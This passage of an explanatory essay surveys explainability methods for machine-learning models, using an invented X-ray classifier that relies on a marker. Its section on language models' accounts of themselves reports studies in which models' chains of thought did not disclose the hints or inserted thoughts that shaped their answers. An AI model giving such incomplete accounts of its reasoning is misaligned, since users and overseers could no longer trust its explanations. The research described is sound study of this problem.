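$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

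*S* is the score for class *c* and *I*₀ is the image. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. The output is a map the size of the image, brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. Because the map shows only magnitudes, it does not distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

If we treat *L* and *M* as continuous quantities, the invented classifier has a gradient of 0.3 for clouding and 0.4 for the marker. These gradients are the classifier's weights, so they are the same for every patient. The gradient therefore reveals the marker fault even when a patient has no marker and the fault is dormant.

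In a real network, the gradient can differ from the effect of removing a feature. If the marker's effect levels off once the marker is bright enough to recognise, the gradient at a bright marker is zero, even though removing the marker would lower the score by 0.4.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, intended these explanations for people such as a loan applicant, who would learn that the bank refused her on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her on £45,000. A program takes the real input and the desired output, then searches for the input closest to the real one that would produce that output.

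Without the marker, the healthy patient would have scored 0.2, and the report would have been "no pneumonia". No other combination of *L* and *M* gives a score below 0.5. This points an investigator very clearly to the fault.

Correct reports are less informative. A healthy patient without a marker scores 0.2, and either clouded lungs (0.5) or a marker (0.6) alone would reverse her report. If the program returns only the first change, the classifier appears to rely on the lungs. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals in many situations, partly because the smallest change is not always the most useful one. With images, the smallest change that reverses a report may also consist of tiny, scattered pixel changes that nobody can see.

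### What a good explanation leaves open

Suppose the engineer chooses a sensible baseline and obtains +0.4 for the marker and 0 for clouding. She now knows that, compared with a patient who has clear lungs and no marker, this patient's extra score came entirely from the marker. She could not have learned this from the accuracy figures.

The explanation does not show that the report was wrong. The ill patient who has a marker, and clouding too faint to see, has the same inputs, so any of these methods gives her the same explanation, but her report is correct. Somebody has to examine the two patients, or wait, to tell them apart.

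The attribution also does not establish that relying on the marker is a flaw, since a similar reliance may be legitimate, as with Kästner's mobile scanners. Watson discusses a model studied by Caruana and colleagues that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Doctors knew that such patients were in danger and sent them quickly to intensive care, where they did better. The explanation that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would be faithful to the model but badly misleading about asthma. Watson complains that people demand faithful explanations without specifying whether they mean faithful to the model or to the process that produced the data. An engineer needs both kinds to find a fault, because the fault lies in the difference between the model and that process.

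She also can't tell from one explanation whether the problem will recur. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter near one input but not overall, or the other way round. We know from the invented classifier's formula, not from an explanation, that the marker adds 0.4 for everyone. A real network might respond to the marker only when the lungs look clear.

These methods cannot show who introduced the dependence, because they take only a model, an image and sometimes a baseline, and none of these contains a record of who chose the training images.

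### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By this they meant that the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. Almost all thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods.

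The researchers turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored patches, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

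Some of the figures make the methods look better than they are. One dataset describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the researchers compared the top five from each explanation. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so feature agreement there could not fall below 0.6 even if the explanations were unrelated.

Other disagreements are less worrying because the methods measure different things. On the same dataset, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradients multiplied by the input values agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a straight path from a baseline to the input. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The invented classifier shows the same pattern. Its gradients are 0.3 and 0.4, but multiplied by the healthy patient's inputs they become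 0 and 0.4. The gradients describe how the score would respond to a change in each feature, while the multiplied values describe how much each feature contributed compared with zero.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so we should expect their explanations to differ even when both are faithful. They also note that many methods sample at random, so the same method may give two explanations of the same prediction, and that settings users do not understand can greatly change the result. Watson adds that the vast majority of methods do not estimate their own error rate, so users have no principled way to prefer one result.

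Krishna and colleagues found that users lacked a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. They showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. When one of the explanations came from KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP in the study, participants chose it two thirds of the time.

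*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right. Two methods that both used the hospital's own patients as a baseline would both assign the marker no contribution.

### The impossibility theorems

The problem so far has been that different questions have different answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves something stronger about one common use of attributions, inferring how a model would behave if a feature were slightly different. For example, a reader might take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, or a zero to mean that the model ignores the feature.

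Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

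A small example contains most of the idea. Let the marker's brightness *m* run from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning no marker. The patient's marker has brightness 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Here are four classifiers that differ only in what the marker adds to the score:

| What the marker adds | Attribution at *m* = 0.8 | If the marker were slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*m* | 0.4 | Score rises |
| 0.8*m* up to *m* = 0.5, then a constant 0.4 | 0.4 | No change |
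| *m* up to *m* = 0.4, then 0.8 − *m* | 0 | Score falls |
| Nothing | 0 | No change |

An engineer who sees 0.4 cannot tell the first classifier from the second, and if she sees 0 she cannot tell the third from the fourth. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every attribution and for any two kinds of behaviour the user wants to tell apart. It follows that, for any rule she might use to draw conclusions from the attribution,

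$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is her chance of detecting that a model responds to the feature when it does, and specificity is her chance of concluding that a model doesn't respond to it when it doesn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so by this standard she does no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the patient and consist of a couple of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to the invented classifier, with its two yes-or-no features.

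The guarantee is also about the worst case, since sensitivity and specificity refer to the least favourable model in the family. Networks trained on real data might never be that unfavourable. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and used attributions to guess how each network would respond to changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets. For this use of SHAP, it is therefore hard to object that the guarantee covers only the worst case.

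It does not affect another use of attributions, which is to predict what happens when a feature is removed. In the table above, the attributions correctly show that removing the marker would lower the score by 0.4 for the first two classifiers and leave it unchanged for the others. An X-ray marker is either there or not, so this may be all the engineer wants to know. In a network where features interact, though, an attribution averages over many combinations of features and may not equal the effect of removing one.

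Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They prove that this can detect a spurious feature, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. In their example, an engineer checks ten pixels where a watermark appears. With about 20,000 runs, she can detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time and never mislabels an insensitive one as sensitive. She needs that many runs because she assumes very little about the model. For the healthy patient, one run with the marker cropped out is enough if somebody has already thought of the marker as a possible cause.

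*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, on ranking features that occur together. Suppose every image with a marker also has a scanner code in the corner. Two training runs may produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying on the marker and the other on the code. A faithful ranking has to put the marker first for one and the code first for the other, so any ranking that stays the same across runs is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two features unranked. The argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a machine-checked proof. This matters for investigations because a developer who retrains a model after a failure and explains the new version may, in good faith, give an accurate explanation that names a different feature from the one the failed model relied on.

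### A language model's account of itself

A user who wants to know why a language model gave some answer can ask the model. Many models also write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the problem before answering. The model's reply and its chain of thought are both local explanations. The model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, without a separate explanation method.

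Suppose a language model that can read images replaced the X-ray classifier, learned the same reliance on the marker, and wrote that a patchy opacity in the left lung suggested pneumonia. A doctor would find this explanation much more convincing than a score of +0.4 on the marker. For the healthy patient, it would be wrong about both the lung and the model's reason for predicting pneumonia.

Researchers usually test such accounts by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model reports using it. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites earlier work in which hints shifted a model's answers even though the chain of thought never mentioned them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tests 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The models gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases.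 The paper reports that in 55.4 per cent of these cases the model's reasoning diverged from the answer it showed the user. The rate ranged widely between models, from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash, so a single figure for language models in general means little.

The paper counts a model as influenced whenever its answer matches the hint instead of the correct answer. Some models would surely have picked the same wrong answer without a hint, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a stricter test. It records a model's answer without a hint, then adds a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, and keeps only the cases in which the model switches.

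Searching for the word "professor" is also not enough to identify disclosure, because a model can mention a hint and then ignore it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses three other language models to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer. A hint that the model mentions only to dismiss does not count. But the judges see only 4,000 characters of reasoning. Reasoning models often write far more than that, so the judges could miss an admission in the rest.

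*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by inserting the cause into the model's reasoning. One inserted thought is that the model should leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Another gives hatred of humans as the reason. The experimenters then check whether the model discloses why Einstein is missing. They conclude that inserted thoughts affect the answers but that models don't disclose this.

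*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends these accounts, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since an account can leave out one cause and be right about the others, as when LIME lists only the most important patches. But an investigator is looking for the cause that should not have been there, so an account that leaves out the hint or the marker fails her purposes even if the rest is accurate.

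*Thought Branches* restarts the model from different points in its reasoning, lets it finish many times, and compares the answers, instead of relying on what the model says about its own reasoning. This can show whether a hint led to one plainly bad step or to a slight bias that built up over many sentences. An engineer could do much the same with the X-ray report by cropping out the marker, having the model write its reasoning again fifty times, and counting how often it still reports an opacity in the left lung.

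## What an explanation of the whole model can show

Engineers usually explain a single report only after something has gone wrong. A global explanation covers all of a model's inputs, so developers can produce one before release, using images they already have. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that such early explanations could help give regulators and users a clearer view of a model. There are several kinds of global explanation, and a fault that is obvious in one can be invisible in another.

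### Shuffling a feature, or setting it by hand

Suppose the developers have 100 test images, 50 with the marker and 50 without. Pneumonia is present in 40 of the patients with the marker and 10 of those without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the patients with pneumonia have clouded lungs and all the others have clear lungs. The classifier is wrong about the 10 healthy patients with markers and right about the other 90 patients.

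Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature no longer carries any information. The developers shuffle the marker values among the 100 patients, leave everything else alone and run the classifier again. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature *j* as

$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

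Here *y* is the true diagnosis and the superscript π marks an input whose feature *j* comes from a randomly chosen patient. The loss 𝓛 is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a right one. Shuffling the marker leaves about 25 of the 50 healthy patients with one, so the classifier makes 25 errors instead of 10 and the marker's importance is 15. Shuffling the clouding instead produces 35 errors, so its importance is 25.

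A marker should have no importance, so the developers now know that something is wrong, and no patient has yet taken an unnecessary antibiotic. But they had to think of the marker before they could test for it. Real images don't come with a column of marker values, so someone must record which images contain a marker, and an editing program must add and remove markers.

The figure of 15 does not tell them whether markers raise scores or lower them. For that they can use partial dependence, the model's average output when every input has the same value *v* for one feature:

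$$PD_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i \text{ with } x_{ij}=v)$$

The average score is 0.35 when the marker is removed from all 100 images and 0.75 when all of them have one. This calculation uses no diagnoses, so the developers can repeat it on unlabelled images from any hospital that plans to buy the classifier.

If every patient at a hospital has a marker, shuffling the markers changes nothing, so the importance is zero. Partial dependence still works, but only if someone tries the value 0, which none of the hospital's images has. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) describes plotting the curve at the values observed in the data, which here would give a single point.

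### Collecting explanations of single predictions

Developers can also compute an attribution for every image and combine them. The usual summary for a feature is its average size, ignoring the sign:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_j(x_i)|$$

If Shapley values fill in missing features with random draws from the 100 images, the marker gets +0.2 for each patient who has one and −0.2 for each patient who does not, while clouding gets +0.15 or −0.15. These values average to zero for both features, so people average the absolute values instead, which gives 0.2 for the marker and 0.15 for clouding.

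The marker matters more than the lungs by this measure, but less by permutation importance. The two results are consistent because the marker moves the score further, while more of the correct reports depend on the clouding.

An average can also hide a pattern that affects only a few patients. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that compare the explanations in a dataset and pick out the unusual ones. If most heatmaps are bright over the lungs and a small group is bright in one corner, the developers will notice that group even if they had never thought of markers. Someone who knows about X-rays still has to examine the group and decide whether the corner matters.

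### An effect that averages to zero

Now change the classifier so that a marker adds 0.4 to an adult's score and subtracts 0.4 from a child's:

$$\text{score}=0.2+0.3L+0.4AM$$

where *A* is 1 for an adult and −1 for a child. The score is not a probability, so it may fall below zero. A classifier could learn this rule if radiographers placed markers mainly beside very sick adults and beside children who had come for routine checks. It harms patients in both groups. A healthy adult with a marker scores 0.6 and goes down as ill. A child with clouded lungs and a marker scores 0.1, and the classifier misses her pneumonia.

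If half the patients are children and half of all patients have clouded lungs, the partial dependence is

$$PD_M(1)=0.35+\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(-0.4)=0.35=PD_M(0)$$

The curve is flat. A reader would conclude that the classifier ignores markers, yet adding or removing one changes every patient's score by 0.4.

Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect with a model trained on simulated data. One feature raised or lowered the outcome depending on whether another feature was positive, but the partial-dependence curve suggested no meaningful relationship. They propose replacing the average curve with a separate one for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the simulation, these curves rose for some cases and fell for others. They also found a milder example in Boston housing data, where the average curve for the age of homes was nearly flat. Predicted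 prices rose with age in areas whose homes had more rooms and fell with age in areas whose homes had fewer.

For the X-ray classifier, the adults' curves rise by 0.4 and the children's fall by 0.4. Several other methods also detect the marker's effect. To compare them, we keep the earlier 100 patients for the classifier that treats everyone alike. For the one that treats adults and children differently, we use 100 new patients from whom it could have learned its rule. They are 50 adults and 50 children, and 25 in each group have markers. Among patients with markers, 20 adults and five children are ill. Among those without, five adults and 20 children are ill.

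| Method | Marker adds 0.4 for everyone | Marker adds 0.4 for adults, subtracts 0.4 for children |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, change from no marker to marker | +0.4 | 0 |
| Individual curves | +0.4 for all | +0.4 for adults, −0.4 for children |
| Permutation importance | 15 | 15 |
| Average size of the Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H-statistic for marker and age | 0 | 0.5 |

Permutation importance still detects the marker because it counts errors, and errors in one group cannot cancel out errors in the other. *Predictability of Machine Learning Algorithms and Related Feature Extraction Techniques* (2023) notes that shuffling a feature also destroys its interactions with other features, so the score includes those interactions. The score does not show that age is involved.

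The H-statistic does. It compares the partial dependence of two features together with the sum of their separate curves, all shifted to average zero:

$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-PD_j(x_{ij})-PD_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

The table gives *H*². A value of 0.5 means that half of the variation in the joint effect of marker and age comes from their interaction. *REPID* (2022) discusses this statistic and develops plots for separate regions of the data, which here would mean one curve for adults and another for children. A two-feature plot like those described in *VINE* (2019) would also show the interaction, with adults going from 0.35 to 0.75 and children from 0.35 to −0.05.

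Opposite effects can cancel in Shapley values as well. Liu and Hiabu (2026) point out in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that a feature's Shapley value combines its average effect with part of its interactions, and that these can have opposite signs. Suppose three quarters of the patients are adults, half of each age group has a marker, and the marker adds 0.4 to an adult's score but subtracts 0.24 from a child's. Its average effect is +0.24. For a child with the marker, the Shapley value is the average of +0.12, from adding the marker before her age is known, and −0.12, from adding it afterwards. Her marker therefore gets a value of zero, although removing it would raise her score by 0.24. The adults' values would still reveal the marker's effect, so developers are less likely to miss it if they look at all the patients than if they look at one child.

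### Inputs that never occur

Shuffling a feature breaks its links with the other features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Someone who shuffles pregnancy runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model learned nothing about pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Partial dependence has the same problem.

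Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and for neural networks. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above three others with exactly the same weight for both kinds of model, and frequently above a feature whose true weight was 20 per cent larger. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. A linear model continues in a straight line where there are no data, but a forest or a network may behave quite differently there.

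*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test to detect when extrapolation is distorting the scores. Hooker and Mentch prefer to avoid the unrealistic inputs, either by shuffling a feature only among otherwise similar cases or by training a new model without the feature's information. In real data on bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant once they retrained the model on the shuffled data.

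These remedies can hide a fault. Suppose again that every image with a marker also has a scanner code in the corner, and no other image has either. If the developers exchange markers only between images that match on the code, nothing changes, so the marker's importance is zero. If they retrain without the marker, the new classifier can use the code and be just as accurate, so the importance is zero again. In both cases, the classifier they plan to sell still uses the marker.

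*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that conditional shuffling changes what the score means. The score then shows whether a measurement adds information that the others lack, which a scientist may want to know, but an engineer looking for a fault wants to know what one particular model does. Hooker and Mentch also recommend testing correlated features in pairs. If the developers shuffle the marker and the code together, they find out that the classifier relies on at least one of the two, without creating impossible images.

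### Simpler models that imitate the original

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, describes global explanation in general as this kind of approximation. Developers run the original model *f* on many inputs and choose, from a family *G* of readable models, the one that comes closest to its outputs:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

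The surrogate learns from the classifier's scores and not from the diagnoses, so if it is any good it should copy the classifier's mistakes.

The behaviour a surrogate can copy depends on the family of models it belongs to. Hooker and Mentch suggest surrogates that add up one curve per feature, and cite work in which these represented a model's overall behaviour better than a combination of local explanations. For the classifier that treats adults and children differently, the marker's curve in such a surrogate would again be flat. A surrogate decision tree could split the patients by age and then by marker. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) uses a surrogate tree this way to confirm an interaction after the individual curves diverge from the average.

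People usually judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the original classifier is run on 1,000 images, of which 200 have a marker. If 190 of those 200 patients have pneumonia, the classifier makes ten errors, all on healthy patients with markers. A surrogate whose only rule is to report pneumonia if the lungs are clouded agrees with the classifier on 990 images and disagrees only on the ten that the classifier gets wrong.

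A developer who saw 99 per cent agreement and a sensible rule about lungs would probably release the classifier. The surrogate is right about all 1,000 patients and describes the classifier that the developers meant to build.

A larger tree would have included the marker but been somewhat harder to read. Measuring agreement separately for different groups of patients also helps, since agreement is zero among healthy patients with markers. But a developer who already knows to check that group hardly needs the surrogate.

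### Testing for a concept

A brightness value for one pixel means little to a doctor, so some methods test for concepts such as "marker" or "enlarged heart". At any given layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers, its activations. The developers gather images with and without markers and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The weights of that classifier give a direction *v*, called a concept activation vector. The developers then compute how fast the pneumonia score *s* changes when the activations *z* move in that direction:

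$$\nu(z,v)=\nabla s(z)\cdot v$$

A common summary is the share of images for which this derivative is positive. If the marker raises everyone's score, the share should be 100 per cent. If it raises adults' scores and lowers children's, the share is 50 per cent, which a direction chosen at random might also give. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) squares the derivative before averaging it, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel.

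Pahde and colleagues warn that the linear classifier may find the wrong direction because of distractors in the data. Suppose one neuron responds to the marker plus the overall brightness of the image, and another responds to brightness alone. The best way to detect markers is to subtract the second neuron from the first, so the concept vector is (1, −1). But a marker changes only the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0). If the model's score adds 0.4 times each neuron, a marker raises the score by 0.4, but the derivative along (1, −1) is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the test would miss the model's reliance on the marker.

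Subtracting the average activations for images without markers from the average for images with them gives the correct direction here, provided the two sets of images are equally bright. Fel and colleagues found that, on pictures of birds, this difference worked better than the trained detectors they tried for stopping a model from relying on the background.

Small objects may also cause problems. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study on chest X-rays, reports good results for enlarged hearts but difficulties with smaller findings such as atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. It attributes these difficulties partly to its image generator, so they might not affect a test on the classifier itself.

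### Features and circuits inside the network

Permutation importance, partial dependence and surrogates describe how outputs vary with inputs. Concept tests examine some of the model's internal activity, but someone has to supply the concept. Researchers who study internal features and circuits try to describe which parts of a network detect the marker and how their output reaches the score. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something in the input, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation together. This kind of explanation is global because the same parts process every image.

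One approach is to look at the images that activate a given neuron most strongly. If they all contain markers, the neuron may be a marker detector. But Pahde and colleagues note that several neurons often respond to the same thing, and that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this with an additional network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally has a single meaning. Fel and colleagues used one to pick out spurious concepts automatically in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

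A classifier may contain a marker feature without using it. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a network represents from what it relies on. For example, a program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's sex without basing its decision on it. Pahde and colleagues describe a related choice between retrieving the images that activate a neuron most and retrieving those for which the neuron matters most to the prediction, and only the second is relevant to what the network relies on.

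*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* shows how wide the gap can be. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to set how much each patch influences the next step. The paper examined all 144 heads in one such network and found one that, on the first X-ray examined, gave 35 per cent of its attention to a single patch containing printed text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, this head attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the rest.

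The researchers then disabled the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9 per cent of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 5.2 per cent of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. The paper concludes that the rest of the network carries the same information, so the shortcut still works with three heads disabled and ordinary tests cannot detect it.

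That is possible, but one would expect the same result if the diagnoses did not depend on the text. Changing the corner and comparing the diagnoses would help to decide between the two, but the paper reports only the effect on attention. The researchers also first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, which could not have learned that hospital text predicts disease. They have good evidence that the head responds to text in corners, but it is still an open question whether any classifier misdiagnoses patients because of it.

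### When a tendency is a fault

Suppose the developers trust their results and conclude that the original classifier adds 0.4 whenever a marker is present. The classifier has this tendency whether or not a healthy patient with a marker ever arrives. Global explanations are therefore well suited to finding dormant faults, which by definition have caused no failures that would reveal them.

To call the tendency a fault, the developers also need to know what the classifier should rely on, and the training data may not settle that. If every ill patient in the data had clouded lungs and a marker, and every healthy patient had neither, a classifier that read only lungs and a classifier that read only markers would fit the data equally well. Fel and colleagues treat a specification as the additional requirement that chooses between such models:

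$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\omega(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

*R* measures the errors of a model with weights θ, ω measures how much the model relies on something it should not, and ε is how much of this reliance people will tolerate. For the marker, ω could be the average squared derivative from the concept test. A global explanation can provide a value for ω, but it cannot establish that ω should include reliance on markers and exclude reliance on clouded lungs.

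The model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death shows why that decision depends on use. Watson imagines a hospital where doctors do not already give such patients extra care and rely on the model alone to decide whom to treat first. The model's low risk estimates would then delay care for people in danger.

McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe which features carry weight, and that a feature gets its weight because it helped the model predict accurately in training. Any justification for relying on the feature, they argue, has to come from the people who chose the data and the training method.

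Even a tendency that everyone agrees is a fault may not explain a particular failure. The marker's weight does not contribute to the failure when the classifier misses a patient who has no marker and whose clouding is too faint to see. Even when the image contains a marker, the marker may not explain the failure. For example, a patient without pneumonia might have old scars that make her lungs look clouded. She has a marker and scores 0.9, so the classifier reports pneumonia. An investigator who had read the developers' global explanation would very likely blame the marker, but without it she would have scored 0.5 and the classifier would still have reported pneumonia.

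## Experiments that plant a known fault and test whether explanations find it

We can tell which explanations of the invented X-ray classifier are right because we know its formula. Nobody has such a formula for a real image network. If a heatmap highlights the marker, the network may rely on the marker or the heatmap may be wrong. If it doesn't, the network may not have the fault or the method may have missed it.

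Researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. In the X-ray case, they would paste a marker onto every training image that shows pneumonia, train a network, and add markers to new images to confirm that it had learned to rely on them. They would then give the network and an explanation method to someone who doesn't know about the markers, and see whether that person finds the fault. They also need a clean network trained on the original images, because otherwise a method that reported a marker fault in every network would get a perfect score.

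### Scrambled networks

The crudest way to plant a fault is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) did this and compared the saliency maps from before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. A linear model's gradients pass this test because they are its weights. A second test compares the maps from a network trained on correct labels with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

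Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a picture of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network was trained on correct or random labels. Some numerical measures of similarity detected differences that people could hardly see. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

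Later papers dispute how much these failures show. A picture of a zero contains only the zero, so any map that highlights the object will look much the same for every network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object and trained different networks to name different objects. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the original tests for ignoring the sign of attributions, and argues that a method can fail them for reasons other than ignoring the weights. The 2021 paper still accepts that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it. But a method that passes the test can still miss a marker, because passing only requires it to respond to the weights.

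### Faults in the data, the weights and the inputs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted more realistic faults and tested about fifteen attribution methods on them, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They scored how alike two attribution maps looked, with 1 meaning identical.

| Where the fault enters | What the researchers did | What the maps showed |
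|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Training data | Gave 10 per cent of the images the wrong label | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was right (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Weights | Randomised the layers one after another, starting at the top | Guided backpropagation and related methods hardly reacted to changes in the higher layers |
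| Inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Maps often resembled those from a network trained on clothing, though the rankings of the pixels mostly had little in common |

The background fault is the most similar to the X-ray marker. The network correctly classified 97 per cent of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo and no animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that put all the importance on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A looser standard compared each map with the one the same method produced for an empty background. By that standard every method scored at least 0.78, and one of the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest, at 0.98. The stricter standard is better evidence because the looser one partly compares a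 method with itself.

The researchers then asked 54 people, most of whom had some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the model for sale.

Participants firmly rejected a network trained on random labels and one whose top layer had been scrambled, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Anyone who knows what a beagle looks like can reject a model that calls it a pug without looking at an explanation map or finding the fault that caused the error.

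A network that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge. The researchers tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, where the background would still lead it to the right breed, so its predictions did little to reveal the fault. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for this one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the average was slightly higher for the faulty network (3.05 against 2.81).

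The paper concludes that participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions. This seems slightly too negative about the two methods whose ratings fell by two points, although the photographs themselves may have caused part of that drop. In the faulty condition, every beagle stood in a canyon and every Saint Bernard in front of a waterfall, so participants could have noticed the pattern without the maps. No comparison group saw the photographs without maps.

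Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may have relied on the predictions because dogs are familiar. An engineer who cannot read X-rays would not recognise a false report of pneumonia, so she would have to depend much more on the map.

### An unmentioned hospital tag

The researchers who compared the maps with the planted backgrounds already knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the user of an explanation does not know where to look. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag in the X-ray, when nobody has told her about the tag.

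They worked with X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. Into these they put a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, always for one class only. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut to class *j*, they calculated a spurious score:

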